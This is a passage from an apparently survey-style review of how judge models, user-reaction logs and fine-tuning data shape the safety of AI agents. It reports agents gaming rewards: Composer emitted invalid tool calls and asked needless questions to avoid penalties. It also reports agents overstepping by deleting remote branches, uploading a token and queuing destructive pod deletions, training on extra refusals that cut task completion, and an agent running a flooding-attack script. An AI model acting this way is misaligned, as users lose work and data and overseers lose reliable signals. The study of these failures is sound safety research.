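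*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) requires a decision before each agent action: carry it out, ask the user first, or refuse. The agents worked on real applications, including a credential store and a medical-records system. The correct label for an action can depend on the user, because some users want to confirm anything irreversible and others have approved routine work in advance. Human agreement on the audited test set reached 92%, while the strongest general models, without training on the task, got around 70–73% right. Some erred heavily in one direction. DeepSeek-V3 asked in only 3.7% of the cases where it should have gone ahead, but went ahead in more than 57% of those where it should have asked.

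*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on whole trajectories. It uses 1,000 tool-using trajectories written by models, about half of them unsafe. Many come in pairs that share a scenario, with the agent handling the risk correctly in only one. Judges had to say whether a trajectory was safe and, if it wasn't, identify the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the resulting harm. The best accuracy on whether a trajectory was safe was 76.4%. Accuracy was much lower when judges had to choose among 14 categories for how the agent failed. GPT-5.4 scored 13.5%, and the best judge, a small model specialised in agent safety, scored 16.5%.

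Locating the error remains hard for models, as the low scores on LongRCA Bench also show. The best-known low score comes from *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), in which people marked 841 errors in 148 traces and models had to find the location and category of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 11%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested the older GPT-4o on the same traces. It never named the exact step and came within two steps on 18% of the traces. Newer models have done better on related tests. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Who&When, where the task is to name one decisive error. The best found the exact step in 52% of short logs and 39% of long ones, though the second figure appears to rest on only 28 logs. In *TRAJDEBUG*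 (2026), the averages over seven datasets were 40% to 46%, even with credit for answers up to three steps early.

| Question for the judge | Possible answers | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Did the phone agent succeed? (Wang and colleagues) | 2 | 91% |
| Was the trajectory safe? (Li and colleagues) | 2 | 76% |
| Carry out, ask or refuse? (Chen and colleagues, general models) | 3 | about 73% |
| How did the agent fail? (Li and colleagues) | 14 | 16.5% |
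| Which step caused the failure? (Zheng and colleagues, short logs) | about 9 | 52% |
| Which step caused the failure? (Zheng and colleagues, long logs) | about 29 | 39% |

The number of possible answers explains only part of the difference. On ATBench, guessing would get about 50% of the safety verdicts and 7% of the failure categories right, if all categories were equally common. GPT-5.4 got 73.7% of the verdicts right, which is nearly half of the way from guessing to a perfect score, but only 13.5% of the categories, which is about 7% of the way. People who checked the whole collection of trajectories changed only 5 safety verdicts but 165 of the finer labels. Those counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the generator had planned each trajectory as safe or unsafe from the start.

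An automatic judge can often determine from the final screen whether the agent succeeded. Whether the agent did only what it was permitted to do is easy to judge only when the record contains the user's wishes, such as a stated limit. The cause of a failure depends on what the agent would have done after a different action, and a transcript of a single attempt doesn't record that.

Some models may have more information about which step was faulty than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The classifier found the faulty step in 47.6% of short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. Training the classifier took labelled examples, so this method reduces the need for human labels but doesn't remove it.

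### Rerunning the agent to find the cause

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used replay and fault injection to label more than 2,000 trajectories. For each failure, an analyser model read the whole record and the correct solution. Starting at the first step, it proposed a small correction to one step at a time, and the agents continued from there. The first step whose correction led to success was labelled the decisive error. For each success, a program corrupted a randomly chosen action, and the researchers kept the altered trajectory if the task then failed.

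A model with 8 billion parameters trained on these labels beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18 percentage points on Who&When, so the labels clearly contain useful information. But the method can identify too early a step as the mistake, because it tries each correction only once and agents vary from run to run. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of reruns even when the correction is useless. The chance that the method picks one of the first five steps by luck is then $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. Running each step several times with and without the correction would reduce this error but require several times as many runs.

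*Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful attempt unchanged up to a chosen step, then inserts a fault. It has 12,326 labelled failures. *ReCast* (2026), which trains on this collection, describes 18 types of error across 15 agent frameworks and notes that the builders kept only faults that turned success into failure. That condition makes the labels reliable, but if the test measured only free space, it would exclude the disk-space example the developer needs, because the agent would still free its 20 gigabytes after the inserted deletion. Inserted faults are also off-policy, like the mistakes in model-written trajectories.

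Replaying an agent's run from a saved state is reliable only if the copy behaves like the original machine. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it made all 24 match. The final scores were the same throughout, so the flaw might not have changed any outcome label, but a developer who compared the copies only with one another would have missed it.

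Rerunning an agent can also test judges' labels. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent many times from points along 47 failed attempts and measured how its chance of success changed. Four judge models had each labelled the first mistake in every attempt. For 66% of their labels, the chance of success did not fall at the labelled step, and only 7 of the 188 labels matched the step with the largest fall. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful attempts. A human reader flagged only one successful attempt, but the chance of success did not fall at half of the steps that were tested from that reader's labels on failed attempts.

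The largest fall usually came early, often when the agent read a file and adopted a wrong idea about the problem. Judges tended to mark a later step, where the agent stated the idea in full or acted on it. Restarting the agent at a point chosen from the measurements raised its estimated success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting it at the step a judge had marked lowered the rate by 3 to 8 points.

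The judges' errors were partly due to the attempts themselves. In 30 of the 47, the chance of success declined over several steps and no single step was decisive. In simulated repetitions, even the full measurement procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time. It also required 331 reruns per failure, and about a quarter of the selected attempts couldn't be replayed accurately.

### From a wrong label to a worse agent

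Suppose 500 of 10,000 trajectories are unsafe, and a judge filters them before supervised fine-tuning but misses 10% of the unsafe ones. If the judge removes no safe ones, 9,550 trajectories remain, including 50 unsafe ones, so the unsafe share falls from 5% to 0.52%.

Real judges also flag safe trajectories. On ATBench, GPT-5.4 missed 12.9% of unsafe trajectories, and its precision implies that it flagged about 40% of the safe ones. At those rates, the filter would remove 435 unsafe trajectories and about 3,760 safe ones. If the developer used all the removed trajectories as examples of bad behaviour, nine in ten of the labels would be wrong. An ordinary pool would probably produce fewer false alarms, because ATBench deliberately includes safe trajectories that resemble unsafe ones.

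It also matters which unsafe trajectories the judge misses. Suppose the 500 unsafe trajectories contain ten kinds of fault, with 50 examples of each, and for each kind the pool also has 50 trajectories in which the agent faced the same situation and acted well. A model that copied these proportions would commit each fault in 50% of such situations. If the judge misses 10% of the unsafe trajectories at random, about five bad examples of each kind remain beside the 50 good ones, and the rate for each fault falls to 9%. If the missed 10% are instead all the deletions of an old archive, the other nine faults disappear and the average fault rate falls to 5%, but the deletion rate stays at 50%.

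Reinforcement learning can make such a blind spot worse than it was before training. Suppose careful clean-ups free enough space in 80% of attempts and deleting the archive always does. An attempt scores 1 if it frees the space and the judge calls it safe, and 0 otherwise. With random misses, deletion scores 0.1 on average and careful work scores 0.8, so training discourages deletion. If the judge always accepts it, deletion scores 1.0 and training favours it. Treat the choice at step 12 as a single decision, and let the agent start by deleting the archive 1% of the time. Under the exact solution on which DPO is based, an advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of deletion by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$ this gives

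$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times e^{0.2/0.05} \approx 0.55,$$

which is a probability of about 36%. With $\beta = 0.02$, it would be over 99%. The agent doesn't need to know anything about the judge. It only has to delete an archive occasionally and score well when it does. As deletions replace the other faults, the judge's miss rate rises from 10% towards 100%, although the judge itself hasn't changed.

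Wang and colleagues found that real judges err in consistent directions. They examined the cases that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of 48 such errors were successes marked as failures. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures marked as successes. Many of these occurred because the judge overlooked a condition in the instruction, such as finding the *nearest* car park. An agent trained with that judge could learn to ignore such conditions.

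They also trained a phone agent four times, each with a different source of reward. Its best success rate on easy tasks was 54.6% with the built-in checks, 45.4% with GPT-5-mini, 42.6% with GPT-5.2 and 39.9% with Qwen. The more accurate sources of reward produced better agents. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but Qwen marked more failures as successes, which fits the idea that rewarding bad behaviour does more damage than failing to reward good behaviour. This evidence is weak, because the agents trained with GPT-5.2 and Qwen tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. The built-in checks' lead may also be exaggerated, because the final test used the same kind of check.

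Errors about whether the agent or the task caused a failure spread in a similar way. If a test is broken and the developer blames the agent, training penalises correct actions. Hu and colleagues found that weaker judges made the opposite error. They attributed the agent's failures to the task and produced plausible but false justifications for the agent's actions. A developer who used such a judge to remove broken tasks would also remove many of the agent's real mistakes.

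### What audits can and can't catch

People can correct these errors without reading every trajectory by auditing a sample and settling the cases on which two judges disagree. For Safety Sentry, two language models labelled each of the 9,203 records, and the researchers settled disagreements and then audited all 1,436 test records. The 92% agreement applies to the test records and may not hold for the 7,767 training records, where an error made by both models could go unreviewed.

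Disagreements are useful when judges make different mistakes. If two judges each miss 50 of the 500 unsafe trajectories, they both miss only about five when their mistakes are independent, but all 50 when they have the same blind spot, and then they never disagree about those 50. Judges from the same developer can be very similar. The two GPT-6 judges agreed on 52 of the 57 attempts that Shen and colleagues showed them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that combining several automated readers doesn't by itself make their attributions reliable, and recommends leaving the final attribution to a person.

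A random audit can easily miss a rare error. If people spend 47 hours reading 200 of the 9,550 trajectories that passed the filter, at 14 minutes each, they have about a 35% chance of seeing none of the 50 unsafe ones. Auditing again after training works much better. If the agent now deletes the archive in 36% of clean-ups, ten new clean-ups will almost certainly include a deletion. But the developer has to look specifically at clean-ups, and the record has to show that the archive was the only copy.

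Planted faults give a more direct test. The developer can insert the deletion into 100 otherwise good clean-ups on servers without a second copy, mix these with the other sequences the judge labels, and count how many of the 100 it passes. If it passes none, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of such cases. The result applies only to faults that somebody thought to plant, in the form they planted them.

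## Records of agents in real use

Real users put agents in situations that testers did not anticipate, and they often react when something goes wrong. Developers can treat each reaction as a free label. Most of the evidence on these reactions comes from coding agents, because programmers were the first to use agents heavily.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to log their work with agents in public repositories. The sessions contain more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined an earlier release of that collection with a second source, for a total of 20,574 sessions. It used a language model to find episodes in which the programmer objected to what the agent had done. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates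 for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. The programmers' reactions are hard to interpret as labels, however, because they were trying to get their work done.

### Reading reactions as labels

An interruption comes at a definite point in a trajectory, but a developer who labelled the step before every interruption as bad would penalise many good steps, because users also interrupt for reasons other than the agent's mistakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, a turn being the agent's work between two user messages. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing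 too much, in 7% the user already had enough help, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the requirements had changed.

The absence of an interruption is even harder to interpret, because nobody may be watching when the agent deletes something. Experienced users let the agent run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users.

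Undone changes and accepted work are easier to measure. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into the users' commits (saved versions of the project), and users deleted most of the rest. Users may delete code because it is wrong, but also because it was an experiment or they chose a different design. Acceptance can be more misleading. When the agent wrote more than 99% of a session's committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, against 55.9% when the person and the agent shared the writing. But an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in the agent-written sessions and 0.15 in the shared ones. Baumann and colleagues point out that users who leave the writing to an agent may also check it less. A reward based on survival would then score the less secure code higher.

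Users answer permission prompts by judging an action before the agent takes it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through their coding tasks. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but they knew that someone was evaluating them.

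Suppose one permission prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command and users respond at these rates. Out of 100,000 prompts, they would refuse about 3,000, including only 14 of the 100 dangerous ones. A developer who used refusals as bad examples and approvals as good ones would then have mostly harmless actions labelled bad and 86 dangerous ones labelled good.

Rewritten instructions contain more information, because the user often says what was wrong. Users in SWE-chat corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. In the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the agent broke an explicit constraint in 38% and went beyond the request in 10%. But 15% arose at least partly from a vague instruction, where the agent may have made a reasonable guess, and in 27% the cause couldn't be determined from the log. Users may also complain several turns after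 the fault, so somebody still has to find the step where it occurred.

An agent's attempts before and after a user's correction aren't a true preference pair, because the agent had the user's explanation only for the second. To teach the agent to get it right the first time, a developer would have to put the improved action back into the original situation and check that the agent could have known to choose it.

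### Retraining on users' responses

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has published the most specific account of training on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which users work with the current version of the company's Composer model, software turns their responses into rewards, and reinforcement learning updates the model. Cursor tests each new version before releasing it. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens. If a session averaged 50,000 tokens, every billion tokens would represent 20,000 sessions.

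The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy, but Jackson and colleagues say the signal is still noisy and training on it takes large batches. The new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often than the previous version's, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. They give no error margins or baseline rates, so it is hard to say how much better the agent became.

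Composer also learned to exploit the scoring. At first, the training system discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and the model began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Later, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The team wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward also favoured asking when the request was clear, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without a correction.

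Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because people trying to get something done will complain. This is plausible for broken code, but in the disk-space example the user gets the 20 gigabytes, perhaps sooner than if the agent had looked for a second copy, and has no reason to complain. A reward based on such responses would tend to favour the deletion.

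GitHub also reports gains from training its Copilot models on Microsoft employees' interactions, including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gives no figures. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, argues that developers who largely ignore feedback after release leave performance "on the table indefinitely". The argument assumes that the deployed agent receives a useful reward signal. Cursor's results support it for editing code, where users see the result and respond, mostly within an hour. They don't show that live training prevents harm that users fail to notice.

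As agents take on longer tasks, Cursor expects users to return only every few hours and judge the finished work. This will produce fewer labels, each covering many more steps.

### Why serious harm is rare in the records

Of the 16,118 episodes, 90.5% wasted the programmer's effort or reduced their trust but did no other harm. Another 8.4% damaged the system in ways that were easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these 11, the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the programmer hadn't yet committed. Damage that was hard to reverse occurred about once in 1,900 sessions, so collecting 1,000 cases would take about 1.9 million sessions. A large developer may have that many sessions, but the 1,000 cases would include many different faults.

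The count of 11 is uncertain. The model that graded the severity of the damage matched the experts' label in only 64% of test cases. The method also detected harm only when the programmer visibly objected, so it missed any harm that the programmer repaired without comment or never discovered.

Users sometimes approve seriously harmful actions. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. The figure was 2.4% in auto mode, where a classifier checks actions in the user's place. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are weak evidence of how common such harm is overall.

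Most of what agents do is brief and low-risk. The median turn in Anthropic's study of autonomy lasted about 45 seconds. In SWE-chat, the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, at 18% of prompts. Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, and Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending a customer an email. Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so these calls can't readily supply trajectories for training.

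Different groups of users also produce different records. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In SWE-chat, users interrupted Claude Code more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than it asked a question (about 3%). SWE-chat contains sessions that programmers chose to publish, so it represents early adopters and leaves out most private company work. An agent trained to match one group's habits might ask too many or too few questions for another.

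A more basic objection to waiting for failures is that real failures harm users. Deleting a backup in a simulated environment harms nobody, but a real record of the deletion exists only because somebody has lost a backup. Collecting 1,000 examples this way would mean allowing 1,000 users to lose theirs.

### Which sessions the terms allow

Developers can't train on everything their agents record. The table summarises the terms in Anthropic's *Data usage*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, GitHub's April 2026 policy update and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, mostly as they stood in mid-2026. The entry for Antigravity, Google's coding agent, is based on terms quoted in *Antigravity data training opt out*, a discussion on the company's developer forum.

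| Developer | Sessions it may use for training | Sessions it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Free, Pro and Max accounts with the training setting on, including Claude Code | Team, Enterprise and API, unless the customer opts in |
| OpenAI | Individual ChatGPT and Codex accounts, unless the user opts out | Business, Enterprise and API, unless the customer opts in |
| GitHub | Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+, unless the user opts out | Copilot Business and Enterprise, and enterprise-owned repositories |
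| Cursor | Users with Privacy Mode off | Users with Privacy Mode on |
| Google Antigravity | Recorded interactions, until the user asks for deletion | Access through Google Workspace or Google Cloud |

Except at Cursor, where it depends on a setting, whether developers can train on a session depends on whether the account belongs to an individual or a business. Production databases and shared servers mostly belong to businesses, so developers are least likely to be able to use the sessions in which an agent could do the most damage. Some employers also restrict the use of individual accounts for work. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids staff to use personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval. Developers can partly fill the gap with sessions from their own employees, as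 GitHub has done, but those employees work in one kind of company and know the product unusually well.

Session records may be deleted before harm appears. Anthropic keeps sessions from individual accounts for five years if the user allows their use in training and for 30 days otherwise. Its standard period for commercial customers is also 30 days. If an agent deletes a backup during a clean-up and the database fails four months later, the record that could explain the missing backup has probably gone, unless the user had agreed to training.

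User ratings are the clearest labels, but they can come with separate rules on training. Claude Code sometimes asks users to rate a session and then to share the transcript, and the terms forbid training on transcripts shared this way. OpenAI, by contrast, may train on a whole conversation if the user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if the user has opted out of training. Codex has a separate setting that allows training on "full environments", which could help a labeller check facts missing from a transcript, such as whether a second copy of an archive existed.

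Withdrawing consent doesn't always remove the data. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, keeps detailed data for a year. It may continue training on that data after the user stops sharing, and may keep using a trained model after deleting the data. Google's *Gemini Privacy Notice* for its Android programming tool allows the company to keep data for up to 18 months in a form it can't trace to a user, so it can't carry out deletion requests during that time. Human reviewers may read the data, so Google asks users not to include confidential information, but a labeller may need that information to judge whether an action was allowed.

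### Incidents and near misses

Public incident reports cover serious failures but rarely include the agent's trajectory. The OECD's monitor, which recorded the loss of the PocketOS database, classifies press articles. Its entry *Anthropic Introduces Claude Code 'Auto Mode' with Safety Guardrails* (2026), for example, discusses whether an article describes actual harm or only a plausible risk, and contains no sequence of commands. A developer could learn from such an entry that a type of failure exists, but could not train an agent directly on it.

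In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues say that a usable log contains everything the agent received, each action and result, and the final output with its grading. They note that instructions often come from several places, including the company that supplies the model, so it can be hard to reconstruct what the agent saw. For rare events such as a deleted database, they recommend a search that misses as few cases as possible, even if it raises many false alarms, because people can check the small number of results by hand.

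Developers' internal records have this detail. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a log of incidents in which agents deleted remote branches (versions of a project on a shared server), uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and attempted changes to a production database. But the company had only 52 real overeager actions to test its classifier on. It explains that each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice and label it. The classifier missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. So few examples are also unlikely to cover the range of situations in which an agent might overstep.

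Blocked actions may be a better source, because the log contains the attempt but the harm never happened. In one case at Anthropic, the classifier blocked an agent that tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units of software running on a cluster) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. After a block, the agent either looks for a safer way or asks the user, so the record often contains a bad action followed by a better one. To use the two as a preference pair, a developer would have to remove the notice of the block, or the agent might learn to be careful only after a block.

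People would still have to check the labels. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, then out of 100,000 actions the classifier would correctly block about 83 of the 100 overeager ones and wrongly block about 400 others, so only about one blocked action in six would be a real example. To collect 1,000 real examples, people would need to review only about 5,800 of roughly 1.2 million actions.

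The cases the classifier misses are probably the most instructive. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which didn't clearly authorise it to overwrite the project's history. The version tested also didn't receive tool results, so it couldn't have checked whether an agent had found a second copy of an archive before deleting the first. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the machine, including whether a repository has uncommitted changes.

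A developer can turn one well-documented incident into many training examples by rebuilding it in a sandbox. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. A developer could build a hundred simulated repositories from that request, varying who owns the branches, whether copies exist and what the user has said about the server.

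## Fine-tuning experiments with good and bad action sequences

A hundred simulated repositories built from one incident could be plenty of training data or far too little. Finding out requires training an agent on such examples and measuring what it does afterwards. Several groups have run experiments of this kind, mostly on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using between 56 and almost 19,000 examples.

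### Refusing harmful questions but not harmful tasks

Many models that refuse to describe a harmful act will carry it out when they have tools. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares refusal rates on AdvBench, which mainly asks for harmful information, and AgentHarm, which asks for harmful tasks that take several actions. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini refused nearly 90% or more of the AdvBench requests, but only 9.1% and 18.2% of the AgentHarm tasks. In one AgentHarm task, an agent asked to flood a website with traffic found and downloaded an attack script, installed the required software and ran the script.

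Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to training. Developers had used examples that look like questions to teach these models to refuse, but a request to download and run a file looks like ordinary work. In imitation learning terms, the agent had reached situations that its demonstrations didn't cover.

To fill the gap, the researchers listed 42 abstract abilities, such as searching the web, managing files and sending email. A language model combined these into chains of one to five actions that could serve a harmful purpose, and the researchers kept 240 after reviewing them by hand. One chain for plagiarism searches the web, manages files and publishes a post. The simulated environment had 86 tools, with several for each ability, so a web search could use Google, Bing, Brave or Baidu. A three-step chain with four possible tools at each step has 64 versions, and a model could write several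 requests for each.

The same chains also produced harmless requests. For example, someone who looks up a topic, saves notes and posts a summary uses the same tools in the same order as the plagiarist. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote refusals for the harmful requests, and Mistral Large carried out the harmless ones in the simulated environment. After filtering out wrong responses and adding 4,010 general tool-use examples from two existing collections, the researchers had 18,749 examples. About 14,700 came from the 240 chains, or roughly 61 per chain.

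Three models were fine-tuned, then tested on AgentHarm's 176 harmful tasks and 176 benign counterparts. Each table cell gives the percentage before and after training.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | Average score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.0 → 79.5 | 0.0 → 2.8 | 69.1 → 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6 → 85.8 | 0.0 → 5.7 | 53.4 → 64.2 |
| Functionary Small (8B) | 52.8 → 88.6 | 0.6 → 12.5 | 45.9 → 53.5 |

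The number of benign tasks that the models refused after fine-tuning varied a lot. Ministral went from refusing no harmful tasks to refusing four in five, and it refused only five benign ones. Functionary, which already refused half of the harmful tasks, improved less, and its refusals of benign tasks rose from one to 22. Two of the models still got better at benign tasks overall, because the training set also contained thousands of examples of competent tool use.

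An instruction to refuse harmful requests was a poor substitute for training. Before fine-tuning, it raised Ministral's refusal rate from 0.0% to 0.6%. After fine-tuning, the same instruction raised the rate from 79.5% to 88.6%, but it also raised the refusal rate for benign requests from 2.8% to 18.2%.

The harmless requests were essential. When Zhang and colleagues left them out of Qwen's training, its score on benign tasks fell from 64.2% to about 35% and it refused more of them. If every training request that involves file and posting tools is harmful, a model can do well in training by refusing whenever it sees those tools. Training for too long also caused unnecessary refusals, so the researchers recommend going through the data about once.

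These ablations removed whole categories of example, so they don't show whether 2,000 examples in the same proportions would have worked as well as 18,749. The "bad" half of the data contains no bad trajectories, because the model refuses before taking any action. That suits training an agent to refuse harmful requests, but an agent could refuse every harmful task in AgentHarm and still delete a backup during a legitimate clean-up.

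### Hazards on the way to a legitimate goal

*Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies requests where the user's goal is harmless but something on the screen is dangerous. The researchers' agent, SCOPE, works from screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard. They wanted it to complete ordinary tasks, work around a hazard when there was a safe way to finish, and refuse when there wasn't.

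They generated the training tasks automatically with a system called SCOPE-Gen, which uses four different language models in sequence. One writes the task, another creates the files and starting state, and a third writes a program $e$ that scores the result between 0 and 1. The fourth builds a correct final state $s^+$ and several states $s_k^-$ that a careless agent might leave behind. SCOPE-Gen then runs the scoring program on all of these and on the starting state $s_0$, and accepts the task only if

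$$e(s_0)=0,\qquad e(s^+)=1,\qquad e(s_k^-)<1\ \text{ for every } k.$$

In one spreadsheet task, the agent has to enter a pay formula in a cell and display the result to two decimal places. The untouched sheet scored 0, the correct one scored 1, and two sheets that each met only one requirement scored 0.5. If a task fails the check, the third model rewrites the scoring program, and SCOPE-Gen discards the task after two failed repairs.

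This check catches programs that reward unfinished work, but it covers only the mistakes that the fourth model comes up with. A program that measures only free disk space would give 0 before the clean-up, 1 after a good one and less than 1 after a clean-up that freed only 15 gigabytes. It would pass the check unless one of the faulty states had 20 gigabytes free but no backup.

Kang and colleagues next added hazards to accepted tasks, leaving the user's goal and the scoring program unchanged. The hazards were deceptive pop-ups, misleading text on the screen, imitation websites, stray login details, and notes with malicious instructions appended. A second program checks after every step whether the agent has fallen for the hazard. The final state alone isn't enough, since an agent might type a password into a fake login page and then clear the field. The total score is

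$$r = r_c \times r_s,$$

where $r_c$ is the score for completing the task and $r_s$ is 1 if the agent never triggered the hazard and 0 if it did so even once. Giving up on a solvable task therefore earns little, and finishing it unsafely earns nothing.

The developer of a server agent could use the same design, with deleting the only backup as the forbidden event. The experiment's five kinds of hazard are different, though. Most are lures that an attacker might plant, whereas nobody planted the old archive, and deleting it helps with the task.

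A larger model, Qwen3.7-Plus, attempted the tasks. The researchers kept 2,199 successful trajectories from 4,344 ordinary tasks, and 460 from 914 tasks with hazards, in which the agent recognised the danger and still finished. They added 81 hand-selected refusals of harmful requests and of tasks with no safe way to finish. The resulting dataset, SATraj-OS, has 2,740 trajectories, all of them good. The researchers discarded attempts in which the agent fell for the hazard.

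### What 81 refusals did

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on different mixtures of these trajectories, using the same number of training steps each time. They tested ordinary ability on the 361 tasks of OSWorld and safety on the 300 tasks of OS-BLIND, where the instruction looks benign but carrying it out in that situation does harm. The figures are percentages.

| Training data | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful outcomes avoided |
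|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.8 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary tasks, hazards | 53.2 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary tasks, 81 refusals | 48.5 | 67.7 |
| Ordinary tasks, more refusals | 43.2 | 66.7 |
| Ordinary tasks, hazards, 81 refusals | 49.7 | 66.3 |

When trained without the 81 refusals, which make up 3% of the full dataset, the agent avoided harm in 13.0% of the safety tasks instead of 66.3%, a difference of 160 tasks. Leaving out the 460 hazard trajectories changed the result by only four tasks.

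So few examples probably sufficed because the model could already refuse. Kang and colleagues argue that training on completed tasks never shows an agent when to stop, and that the refusal examples mostly shifted the point at which it stops. This resembles the theoretical case in which fine-tuning only has to choose between two policies the model already has, where Foster and colleagues' bound gave about 350 demonstrations. The smaller model also became much more cautious than its teacher, which produced most of the training trajectories and avoided harm in only 5.0% of the safety tasks.

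Replacing the hazard trajectories with further refusals lowered task completion from 49.7% to 43.2% and didn't improve safety. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the hazard trajectories, which show an agent noticing something suspicious and continuing with the task. But the agent trained with neither hazard trajectories nor extra refusals still completed 48.5% of tasks, so the extra refusals seem to have caused most of the drop. When the number of training steps is fixed, each additional refusal replaces an example of finishing a task. It also makes stopping more common in the training data, so an agent may stop when a task is merely difficult.

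A difference of 6.5 percentage points is only about 23 tasks, and Kang and colleagues list a single random seed for their training. The loss from extra refusals is therefore less certain than the gain from the first 81 refusals, which is far too large to be due to chance.

The measure is 100 minus the percentage of tasks in which the harmful outcome occurred, so it doesn't show what the agent did in the tasks where it avoided harm. An agent gets the same credit for finishing safely, refusing, or failing to find the right button, and an agent that took no action would score 100%.

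Clumsiness probably explains little of the improvement, because the agent became better at ordinary tasks over the same training. The original model also avoided harm in only 5.0% of the safety tasks, so it can't have failed by accident in more than that. Since the refusals caused most of the gain, the agent probably avoided most harms by refusing. Some of these tasks may have had a safe way to do what the user wanted. On the disk-space task, an agent that refuses keeps the backup but leaves the disk full, and it would score the same on this measure as one that clears the caches.

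The agent kept most of its caution after further training. Kang and colleagues gave it up to 100 rounds of reinforcement learning on a separate set of 961 ordinary tasks, with a score that rewarded only completion. It then completed 54.2% of OSWorld tasks and avoided harm in 64.3% of the safety tasks. A much longer run might reduce its caution further, since the score didn't reward avoiding harm.

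### Safety training from 55 tasks

An even smaller dataset comes from Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*. They studied users who spread a harmful goal over several requests. In their example, none of the requests looks dangerous alone. The user asks for a function that returns a delete command, then for one that returns the machine's top-level folder, and finally asks the agent to combine the two and run the result.

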